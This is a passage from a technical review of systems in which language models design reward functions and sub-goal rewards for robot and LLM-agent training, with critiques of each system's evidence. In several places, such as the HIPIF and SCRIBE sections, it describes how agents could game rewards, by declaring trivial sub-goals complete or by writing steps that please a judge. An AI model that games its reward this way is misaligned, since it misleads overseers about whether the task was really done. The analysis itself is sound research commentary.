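The package problem is the main example in Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Meta in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*. Their system, RDA, keeps Eureka's cycle of training and revision but adds a list of sub-goals and judges the trained behaviour against each one. It uses GPT-5, a reasoning model that also accepts images, and works as follows:

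1. GPT-5 reads the instruction, an image of the scene and the environment's code, including the success condition. It writes a list of sub-goals, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one.
2. It writes several rewards based on the list. Each is a weighted sum of factors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a large bonus for success.
3. A policy trains on each reward.
4. GPT-5 examines images from the policy's attempts alongside the factor values. It gives each sub-goal a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why.
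5. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score. GPT-5 may reword one sub-goal, then writes new rewards that address the failures.

RE-GoT also gives the model feedback from videos. RDA ties the feedback to a particular sub-goal, which shows which part of the code needs to change. But the number of sub-goals is fixed, so if the first list leaves one out, GPT-5 can only add it by rewording another.

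In the package task, the instruction tells a simulated humanoid to walk towards the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. An early reward produced a robot that leaned its torso against the box. GPT-5 had listed placing both hands on the box as a sub-goal, so it scored that sub-goal 0.5 and reworded it to require continuous contact with both hands. It also changed the reward for pushing. In simplified form, the new code is:

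```python
both_hands = min(left_contact, right_contact)
reward_forward = forward_progress * both_hands
```

If contact is 0.3 for the left hand and 0.1 for the right, the robot now gets only a tenth of the reward for moving the box forward. As with LAMARL's product of factors, pushing fast can't make up for a hand that isn't touching the box.

In an early round, the robot already delivered the package every time, but its behaviour scored only 0.30 for agreement with the instruction. The success rate alone would have given no reason to keep revising the reward. By the last round, agreement had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward.

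But the instruction doesn't mention hands. A robot that leans on the box is behind it, in contact with it and pushing it, so it arguably does what it was told. The requirement for two hands came from GPT-5's sub-goals, and the later rounds enforced that interpretation. Lee and colleagues wanted the robot to use its hands, so the interpretation was right. If GPT-5 had misread the instruction, the same process would have made the policy follow the misreading more and more closely.

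### What the sub-goals add to RDA

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka on 12 robot-arm tasks from ManiSkill and four longer, whole-body humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. Both systems used GPT-5 and the same amount of computation. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward | ManiSkill: agreement | ManiSkill: success | HumanoidBench: agreement | HumanoidBench: success |
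|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly higher than RDA |
| Human-written, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the shorter tasks, Eureka did almost as well as RDA, although only RDA solved the hardest one, plugging a charger into a socket. On the humanoid tasks, RDA's policies matched the instruction much better than Eureka's but succeeded slightly less often. On the journal's cover page, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that RDA succeeded less often on some tasks and say their main contribution concerns alignment with the instruction.

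The agreement scores come from GPT-4.1, which rated five videos of each policy four times each. This somewhat favours RDA, because RDA chooses its rewards using GPT-5's judgement of similar images, while Eureka doesn't optimise for such judgements. If the two OpenAI models miss the same faults, RDA's policies will score well despite them. The 0.23 gap on HumanoidBench is probably too large for this bias to explain fully, and throwing a package clearly breaks an instruction to maintain contact. Human ratings would still be more convincing.

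An ablation on the charger and package tasks added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time:

| Version | Agreement | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Also starts training from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also judges the behaviour from images | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Also uses sub-goals (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Nearly all of the improvement in agreement comes from looking at the behaviour. The sub-goals add 0.02 to agreement and 0.17 to the success rate. Lee and colleagues think the sub-goals help the charger task in particular by assigning credit to the delicate step of insertion. That is plausible, but two tasks with three seeds each make six runs, and one failure in six would give a success rate of 0.83, so the gain in success could be due to a single run.

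The number of rewards per round made a larger difference. With one reward per round, the full system succeeded 20% of the time and scored 0.46 for agreement. With two, it succeeded 51% of the time and scored 0.58, and with eight it succeeded 100% of the time and scored 0.84. All three versions had the sub-goals and the visual feedback, so neither makes up for having only one candidate per round.

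For the charger task, GPT-5 listed sensible sub-goals: move above the charger, grasp it, lift it, align it with the socket and insert it. But the printed first reward can still favour waiting just short of the goal over finishing. It has eight weighted factors, including 8 points for success. A robot that holds the charger well aligned but 6 millimetres from its final position, just outside the 5-millimetre tolerance, can earn up to about 6.6 per step from the other factors. If the episode ends at success, the robot gets at most 14.8 for finishing, so it does better by waiting for three steps. If the episode continues after success, the robot gets the bonus at every step and the problem disappears. RDA's prompt calls for "a large, one-time terminal reward" but has no instruction to compare it with what the robot could earn by waiting.

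Another factor in the same reward favours a gripper whose orientation matches the charger's. The printed environment description doesn't state which way the gripper's axes point when it reaches down, so GPT-5 couldn't tell from the prompt whether matching orientations makes a good grasp. The same gap led to LaRe's "upright" factor.

Lee and colleagues also found that the rewards for different sub-goals can conflict. In a basketball task, the robot had to catch the ball and then throw it at the basket. The reward for catching consistently discouraged it from trying to throw, just as the reward for holding the cup discouraged the arm from letting go. Five rounds of revision did not fix the problem in the basketball task. Lee and colleagues suggest telling the policy which sub-goal it is currently on, as PRM4RL does.

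### LEARN-Opt: the model writes the success measure as well

RDA judges behaviour against the instruction, but its prompts still include the benchmark's success condition. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system that is meant to work without a success condition. It receives a one-sentence objective and a written description of the environment's observations, actions and episode-ending conditions. It doesn't need the source code.

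In LEARN-Opt, a language model writes eight reward functions, and a policy trains on each. To choose among them, the model reasons step by step about what good behaviour looks like, proposes a measurement, and writes code that calculates it from the recorded episodes. It then writes a function that ranks the candidates. LEARN-Opt repeats this process to get three independent "analysers", which vote on the best reward. The model revises the winner over five rounds, using the analysers' measurements as feedback.

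Chain-of-thought prompting is therefore used here to help define success rather than the reward. This could be a good use for it, since Eureka shows that training results can correct a poor reward, but nothing in such a search corrects a poor success measure. Voting gives some protection when one of the three analysers picks an odd measurement, but none when all three make the same mistake.

Cardenoso and Caarls checked the analysers on 150 sets of trained candidates by comparing their choices with those made using hand-written measures. Agreement improved with more analysers, but not significantly beyond three. It got worse when each analyser used more measurements. One well-chosen measurement apparently works better than several that give conflicting rankings.

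### Ten runs and one good reward

In the main experiment, Cardenoso and Caarls ran the full search ten times per task for both LEARN-Opt and Eureka, using gpt-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model. They then trained four new policies on each final reward, with random seeds that the search had not used. They scored these policies with hand-written measures that Eureka, unlike LEARN-Opt, had used during its search.

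| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka: mean of 10 | Eureka: best | LEARN-Opt: mean of 10 | LEARN-Opt: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
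| Cabinet, share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

On all five tasks, the average run of each system ended with a worse reward than the one that comes with the simulator. The best of each system's ten runs beat the simulator's reward on four of the five tasks. A single run of either system would most likely have ended with a worse reward than the simulator's on several of these tasks, even after training 40 policies.

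The number of runs needed to find a good reward depends on the task. On Ant, LEARN-Opt's standard deviation across runs was 2.50, and its best result was about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. This suggests that many runs did reasonably well and a few very bad ones pulled down the average. On the cabinet task, the best result was about two standard deviations above a mean close to zero, so most runs probably failed. If half of all runs beat the original reward, four runs give a 94% chance that at least one will beat it. If only one in five does, it takes 11 runs to raise that chance above 90%.

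Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best run using the hand-written measures that LEARN-Opt is meant to make unnecessary. A user without such a measure would have to rely on the analysers to choose among the ten final rewards, which would probably give a somewhat worse result. Cardenoso and Caarls also used the same four training runs to select the winner and to score it, which slightly inflates the best scores.

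Some of the spread comes from training and not from the rewards. On the cabinet task, LEARN-Opt's best result was 0.82 with the random seed used during the search, but 0.52 on average with new seeds. Someone who only wants a working policy can keep the one that scored 0.82, but the difference matters if they want to use the reward again, for example after changing the robot.

A better success measure can reduce the spread. With hand-written measures, LEARN-Opt's average on Ant rose from 5.30 to 7.01 and the standard deviation fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The quadcopter results improved similarly, so much of the trouble on those two tasks came from the measures the model had written. However, the humanoid and cabinet averages hardly changed, and the cartpole average got worse.

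Information about the environment also mattered. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's failure on the cabinet task to a mismatch between the objective and the source code it received. The objective is to open the cabinet door, but the hand-written measure is how far a drawer has opened. Training feedback may not reveal such a misunderstanding if no policy ever opens the drawer.

Larger models did not remove the need for repeated runs. The researchers tried six models, including a reasoning model, and one combination of two. Almost all of them produced rewards that did worse on average than the original. None of these was a frontier model, even in 2025. But the button-pressing rewards that Claude Opus 5 wrote in 2026 had success rates from 0% to 89%, which suggests that stronger models still produce rewards of very uneven quality.

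### Keeping good factors between rounds

If good rewards depend partly on luck, it makes sense to keep the parts that worked. Eureka asks the model to rewrite the whole program in each round, so a useful factor can disappear while the model is fixing another. *MLREF*, from August 2026, stores factors in a pool that is kept between rounds.

In each round, the model proposes changes to three copies of the pool of factors, and MLREF builds a reward from up to five factors in each copy. After training, MLREF discards any copy whose policy scored more than a set margin below the best so far. It merges the remaining copies, keeping the best-performing version of each factor. If it discards all three, it returns to the previous pool and tells the model what failed.

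Each factor's weight comes in equal parts from the model's own proposal and from the correlation between the factor's value and the success score during training. The correlation gives MLREF evidence about each factor separately, but it can mislead. For example, a factor for arm speed might rise with success only because a competent arm moves faster.

MLREF also has the model describe the task before it designs any factors, including the success condition, behaviours that might achieve it, and ways an agent could seem to make progress without finishing. Unlike RDA, MLREF discourages sub-goals: "Do NOT assume the task must be solved in well-defined stages or steps." It also tells the model that success may come from aggressive or unstable movements, an assumption that can raise scores in a simulator but would be a poor one for a robot carrying a cup.

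On average, MLREF outperformed the better of Eureka and RF-Agent by 25.2% on seven locomotion tasks and by 6.6% on ten manipulation tasks. All three systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in its reasoning mode. Most of the locomotion lead comes from the cabinet task, where the robot succeeded 99.7% of the time with MLREF, 70.1% with RF-Agent and 39.7% with Eureka. This task's stretched scale also distorted RF-Agent's averages. Without it, the recalculated locomotion averages are about 1.6 for Eureka, 1.6 for MLREF and 1.5 for RF-Agent. MLREF was best on only two of the ten manipulation tasks.

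Three years after its release, Eureka performed about as well as two much more elaborate systems on most of these tasks. It used a newer reasoning model and a prompt that contains no sub-goals.

The ablations nevertheless suggest that written analysis helped within MLREF. The table gives scores on three tasks.

| Version | Ant | Block Stack | Bottle Cap | Average, % of full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
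| Full system | 12.47 | 0.313 | 0.987 | 100.0 |
| No pool | 11.51 | 0.085 | 0.988 | 73.2 |
| No weights based on correlation | 11.68 | 0.044 | 0.829 | 63.9 |
| No written analysis | 9.58 | 0.057 | 0.639 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o instead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.77 | 0.101 | 0.041 | 40.9 |

Removing the analysis hurt performance more than removing the pool, even though the model could reason privately before every answer. The version without analysis still received the raw training results, so the drop is evidence that prescribed reflection helps beyond the feedback itself. The size of the effect is uncertain because the full system's standard deviation across training seeds on Block Stack was 0.244, almost as large as its score. Excluding that task, the version with no pool averages about 96% of the full system's score, and the version with no analysis about 71%. Changing the language model mattered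 more than removing any one part.

The system in Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, published in April and called CoUR, also treats factors separately. The model writes several versions of each factor. CoUR compares them by their text and by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what the code does, and calculates an uncertainty score:

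U = 1 − max(S<sub>text</sub>, S<sub>semantic</sub>)

If the versions score 0.4 for similarity of text and 0.9 for similarity of meaning, U is 0.1, and CoUR can reuse the factor. If U is high, the model rewrites it. U measures how much repeated samples disagree before any training, but samples can agree and still be wrong. For example, five copies of LaRe's "upright" factor, which favours lying down, would have an uncertainty of zero.

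CoUR then tunes each factor's weights and constants separately with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to predict which values are worth trying next. Each factor has its own objective, such as how closely a walking robot keeps to its target speed. This makes each search smaller, but it can miss conflicts between factors. In the cup task, the best setting for "hold the cup", judged alone, makes the arm hold it for the whole episode, which becomes a problem only when the factors are combined. Mo's formula includes optimised weights for the combination, but the paper doesn't explain how CoUR finds them.

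Mo reports that CoUR averaged a normalised score of 5.62 on Isaac Gym, against 2.66 for Eureka and 2.78 for Text2Reward. On the Bi-DexHands tasks, CoUR succeeded 65.6% of the time, against 55.3% and 56.9%. The ablations don't account for an Isaac Gym score about twice that of the other methods. Separate tuning improved the score by 12.4% on average, and the uncertainty score mainly saved training time. Mo doesn't give scores for individual tasks, so one task with a stretched scale could be raising the average. The paper also doesn't name the language model, and a stronger one could produce much of the gain.

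### Model calls and training runs

The table compares the resources a search requires. The model call counts are estimates based on the published procedures and exclude calls to repair code that crashes.

| System | Policies trained | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, one search | 5 × 16 = 80 | about 80 |
| RDA, ManiSkill | 5 × 4 = 20 | at least 45 |
| RDA, HumanoidBench | 5 × 8 = 40 | at least 85 |
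| LEARN-Opt, one search | 5 × 8 = 40 | about 20 to 50 |
| MLREF, three searches | 3 × 9 × 3 = 81 | about 300 or more |

RDA's total depends on how many attempts GPT-5 examines per policy, and the table assumes one. LEARN-Opt's total depends on whether the model writes its eight rewards in one reply or in separate replies. The table omits CoUR because Mo reports only relative reductions: 20% fewer training iterations with the uncertainty score, and 25% less computation when Bayesian optimisation adjusts the numbers instead of the language model.

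Getting a dependable result takes more compute than running one search. Eureka trains 400 policies per task across its five restarts, and LEARN-Opt trains the same number across its ten runs. The compute needed per policy also varies. RDA trains each robot-arm policy for 50 million steps, so its 20 policies take a billion steps.

Extra prompting takes few resources compared with training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RF-Agent's additional model calls added $0.14 to the cost of a search on the Ant task, while each policy on Isaac Gym took roughly seven minutes to train. A few prescribed steps are therefore worth including if they save even one or two training runs per search. The gains from RDA's sub-goals and MLREF's written analysis are both uncertain, but either, if real, would be large enough to justify the extra prompting.

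## Sub-goal rewards for training language-model agents

A language model can also be the agent that learns from the reward. It reads a description of its situation, such as a room or a web page, and writes its next action as text, for example "open cabinet 2". Training adjusts the model's own weights. Rewards are often sparse here too. An agent may take 30 steps to put a mug in a cabinet and get a single score at the end.

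Sub-goals can provide rewards before the agent finishes the task. Either a program detects when the agent reaches one, or a second language model reads the agent's work and scores it.

### From a tracked state to fixed rules

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a program in *From History to State*. (This Xie is not the lead author of Text2Reward.) Their agents do household chores in ALFWorld, buy products in WebShop and carry out experiments in SciWorld, all text environments. Each agent first learns to imitate expert demonstrations, then improves through reinforcement learning.

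A hand-written program called a tracker follows each attempt. After every action it updates a few fields, such as what the agent is holding. The agent sees these fields in place of its full history, and the reward uses them too:

r = r<sub>env</sub> + r<sub>progress</sub> − r<sub>error</sub> − r<sub>step</sub>

The first term is the environment's measure of success. GPT-5.5 drafts rules for the other three before training starts: rewards for progress towards sub-goals, penalties for errors, and a small penalty for every step. The prompt requires each rule to be computable from the tracker's fields, the action and the new observation, and forbids using a language model as a judge during training. Xie and colleagues check the draft by hand and then implement it as fixed code.

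The prompt printed in the paper is for putting an object into a receptacle. It lists seven kinds of action, six tracker fields and four sub-goals in order: find the object, take it, reach the destination, place it. It also gives examples of how the tracker moves between sub-goals and names the kinds of error to penalise. The table pairs parts of the prompt with the final ALFWorld rules.

| In the prompt | Final rule | Reward |
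|---|---|---|
| "Take" gives way to "reach the destination" once the agent holds the target object | Advance to the next sub-goal | +1.0 |
| Leaving the destination before placing the object is a regression | Regress at a late stage | −0.3 |
| Revisiting a location without new evidence is not progress | Revisit a location | −0.1 |
| Penalise wrong-destination behaviour | Go to the wrong destination | −0.3 |
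| Discourage wandering with a small cost | Take any step | −0.01 |

Engineers had therefore broken down the task before GPT-5.5 received it. GPT-5.5 had to turn the description into exact conditions and numbers, and the prompt has no instruction to write out any reasoning. Xie and colleagues print the final rules but not the draft, so readers can't tell how much changed in the human check.

Suppose the task is to put a mug in a cabinet. The agent sees the mug on a countertop, takes it, walks to the cabinet, opens it and puts the mug inside. It receives 1.0 for each of the four sub-goals, 0.2 for reaching the cabinet, 0.2 for opening it, 0.5 for a correct placement and 3.0 for success. The total after step costs is about 7.9, and more than half of that is for progress.

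An agent might be able to collect these progress rewards repeatedly, as with the bonus for grasping the cup. The SciWorld rules give each milestone bonus only once, but the printed ALFWorld rules include no such limit. If putting the mug back on the countertop returned the tracker to an earlier sub-goal, the agent would lose 0.3 for regressing and gain 1.0 for taking the mug again. Repeating this a dozen times would earn more reward than finishing the task, unless another penalty applied. Potential-based shaping would rule out such a loop.

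The agents' high success rates suggest that they didn't learn this behaviour, but they had little opportunity to. Reinforcement learning on each household task family used 200 games with four attempts each, and the training objective penalised the agent for moving far from the policy it had learned by imitation. Longer training would be a harder test of the rules.

### What the drafted rewards add

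The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The ALFWorld and SciWorld tests use task variants that were not in the training data.

| Environment | Untrained, with tracker fields | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.0% | 61.7% | 89.6% |
| WebShop | 22.5% | 62.2% | 76.8% |
| SciWorld | 4.9% | 52.0% | 66.4% |

Only part of the last improvement comes from the drafted rules. Xie and colleagues also trained a WebShop agent with just the reward for the final outcome, and it succeeded 72.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning without the rules therefore added 10 points, and the rules added another 4.6. Those 4.6 points equal 23 of the 500 test goals, and each version was trained only once, so some of the gain from the rules could be luck.

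The rules raised WebShop's average score, which gives partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the requirements, only from 83.1 to 84.0. They seem mainly to turn near misses into exact purchases, which makes sense because they reward the agent for selecting required options, such as a size or colour, and penalise it for buying too early.

The tracker's fields matter more than the rewards computed from them. When Xie and colleagues hid the fields from the agent, its success rate after training was 61.2%, which is 15.6 percentage points lower.

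Another experiment tested whether a model could write the whole interface. GPT-5.4 generated a new WebShop tracker and new reward rules without access to the hand-written tracker. The generated code ran on all 15,111 states from the demonstrations and passed every check, including whether it read product titles correctly. For imitation, it worked about as well as the hand-written tracker, with 61.2% success against 62.2%. But reinforcement learning then raised success only to 65.8%, compared with 76.8% for the original system.

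This result is also lower than the 72.2% the hand-written tracker achieved without any drafted rules. The generated rules may therefore have been worse than none, although the trackers also differed and the generated version was run only once. Replaying demonstrations showed that the code ran and read the pages, but not how poorly it would work as a training signal.

Neither experiment varies the prompt used to draft rewards. Xie and colleagues don't compare it with a shorter prompt or with rules written entirely by people. They also don't test whether repeated drafts agree, although rewards for robots varied widely between samples.

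### SCRIBE: a language model scores each sub-goal

Code can track whether an agent has picked up a mug, but code that follows a mathematical argument is much harder to write. *SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) trains models to solve mathematical problems and call software tools, and rewards them for how well they complete each sub-goal. Another language model, rather than code, assigns the scores.

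The process starts with a structured prompt, which a model uses to break a solution into sub-goals that solve the problem when completed in order. For each sub-goal, it lists the main skill required and the step that applies it. For example, a sub-goal might be to maximise an expression under a constraint, with constrained optimisation as the skill.

Jiang and Ferraro then group similar sub-goals into skill types, 424 for mathematics and 503 for tool use. Each type has a scoring guide from 0 to 3, with a list of common mistakes. One guide covers drawing a conclusion from a bound. If the answer must be a whole number, a solution that stops at c < 44.75 without concluding that c is at most 44 scores 2. A solution that assumes a maximum equals its upper bound, without showing that the bound is attainable, scores 1.

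During training, a small model splits each attempt into sub-goals and finds the matching guides. GPT-5-mini then assigns scores, and their weighted average makes up 30% of the reward. The other 70% depends on the correctness of the final answer.

Jiang and Ferraro use guides because a judge without one is inconsistent. It may give a high score to flawed reasoning because the final answer is right, or mark down a sound approach for a harmless syntax error. They compare SCRIBE with a baseline in which the same judge scores individual steps without the skill types. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, SCRIBE raised accuracy from 92.3% to 95.8% on MATH500 and from 51.7% to 63.3% on AIME25, a set of competition problems. The score on BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, rose from 44.6 to 51.3. This comparison changes both the unit of scoring and the criteria, so it doesn't show how much the sub-goals contribute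 without the guides.

The results also depend heavily on how much weight the judge's scores have:

| Benchmark | Untrained model | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.1 | 92.1 | 95.8 | 91.0 | 82.7 |
| AIME25 | 43.3 | 51.7 | 63.3 | 51.7 | 33.4 |
| BFCL | 33.0 | 33.3 | 51.3 | 36.1 | 29.9 |

At a weight of 0.7, the model performed worse after training than before, possibly because it learned to write steps that score well instead of steps that lead to correct answers. Jiang and Ferraro don't test this explanation. They also report these results on the same benchmarks as their main results. If they used these results to choose the weight of 0.3, the main results somewhat overstate the method's benefit.

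### The test of prompt wording

The results of a method that relies on prompts and a judge should not depend on small changes in wording. Jiang and Ferraro compared their main prompt with two alternatives for mathematics, M1 and M2, and two for tool use, T1 and T2. This is a sensible test, and few papers on sub-goal rewards include one. But they report the agreement in sub-goals and scores only in words, without a statistic, and don't state how many problems they used, so the test is weak evidence that the wording doesn't matter.

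A high rate of agreement between the two prompts can arise by chance. If the judge gives the top score to 90% of sub-goals under each prompt, the two sets of scores would match at least 81% of the time even if they were unrelated. A useful report would correct for chance agreement and separately count how often both prompts identify the same flawed steps.

The stated sample sizes of two other checks are small for a system with 927 skill types. In one, the judge re-scores 20 fixed sub-goals from each of the two task types five times. These 40 sub-goals can cover at most about 4% of the skill types. The other is a human check of 100 sub-goals.

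### Computed rules compared with model judges

Rules that code can evaluate take much less computing power to run. SCRIBE's mathematical training uses about 10,000 problems with eight attempts each, so its judge must assess about 80,000 attempts in one pass through the data. Once fixed, Xie and colleagues' rules would score the same number without any model calls. However, each new family of tasks needs its own tracker, and the work of building it partly offsets the saving.

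Computed rules also always give the same attempt the same reward, so a change in the results can't come from the scoring. A judge's scores may vary between calls or shift if the provider updates the model.

Perhaps the greatest advantage is that people can check the rules for mistakes before training. For example, the WebShop rules deduct 0.08 when the agent clicks on a product it has already visited. An agent that looks at one pair of shoes, checks a second and returns to buy the first loses reward for sensible comparison shopping. The penalty is small compared with the 3.0 reward for an exact purchase, but a reviewer can see it and decide whether to keep it. People can read SCRIBE's guides too, but they can't tell from a guide how GPT-5-mini will apply it to a particular solution.

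The drawback is that the reward can't respond to anything the tracker doesn't record. The WebShop rules reward selecting a required option on any product, so an agent can earn 0.15 for choosing the right size of the wrong shirt. Only the final purchase score reflects the mistake. The tracker also has to parse the request correctly. When Xie and colleagues reworded the shopping instructions, the trained agent's success fell from 76.8% to 72.2%, even though the tracker still received the original wording. In real use, the tracker would have to parse the new wording too.

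A repeatable rule can still be wrong, and an agent can easily exploit an error that occurs in the same way every time.

### HIPIF: penalties for clear errors only

A more cautious approach is to give no rewards for progress and penalise only obvious mistakes. *HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this partly to limit reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing the task.

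The agent in HIPIF writes its own sub-goals. At every step, it follows a fixed prompt to state whether the current sub-goal is complete and then reflect on what to do next. It then writes either a new sub-goal and the first action toward it, or another action for the current sub-goal. The agent could easily exploit a bonus for completing sub-goals by setting trivial ones and declaring them complete.

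Success is worth 10 and failure 0. Hand-written rules deduct 0.1 for each of four errors:

- The sub-goal names no object or location found in the environment.
- The attempt succeeds, but one of its sub-goals ends with a message such as "Nothing happens".
- The same action produces the same observation for the third time within a sub-goal.
- The output lacks the required tags.

Each step's score is the result of the whole attempt minus that step's penalties. A step in a successful attempt therefore scores at least 9.6, and one in a failed attempt scores at most 0, even if it incurs no penalties.

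Penalties this small can still affect learning, especially when all the attempts at a task have the same outcome, because of how training scales the scores. For each step, it subtracts the mean score across eight attempts at the same task, then divides by the standard deviation. If half the steps come from successful attempts, the standard deviation is about 5 and a penalty of 0.1 hardly matters. But if all eight attempts fail and one step in ten has a penalty, the standard deviation is only 0.03, which puts the penalised steps three standard deviations below the mean.

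Diao and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 on two household simulations, ALFWorld and VirtualHome, and on ScienceWorld (also called SciWorld). The table gives success rates.

| Model and version | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, full system | 96.1% | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| 3B, no penalties | 90.3% | 57.9% | 57.0% |
| 3B, no reflection | 87.8% | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| 7B, full system | 99.2% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
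| 7B, no penalties | 91.4% | 62.8% | 69.2% |
| 7B, no reflection | 93.8% | 61.2% | 66.4% |

The penalties add between 2.3 and 7.8 points, about as much as Xie and colleagues' larger set of rules added on WebShop. The tasks and models differ, so this doesn't establish which approach is better, but it suggests that a few conservative rules can be enough to help. Diao and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across training runs.

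Removing the prescribed reflection usually lowered performance more than removing the penalties. The reflection appears to help the smaller model more, particularly on ScienceWorld, where it adds 15.6 points for the 3B model and 5.1 for the 7B model. (The 87.8% for ALFWorld seems too high, since the six task types in that row average about 81%.) These results are evidence for structured prompting of the agent, not of a model that writes rewards.

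Whether an action is a "clear" error can depend on interpretation. In ScienceWorld, an agent may have to wait for something to change, but it is penalised for a third wait with the same observation even if waiting is correct. The first rule could also penalise "find a mug", a sensible sub-goal before any mug is in view, depending on whether the task description counts as part of the environment. Diao and colleagues found that training was less stable when they penalised the first repetition instead of the second, so it seems better to penalise an action only when there is stronger evidence that it is a mistake.
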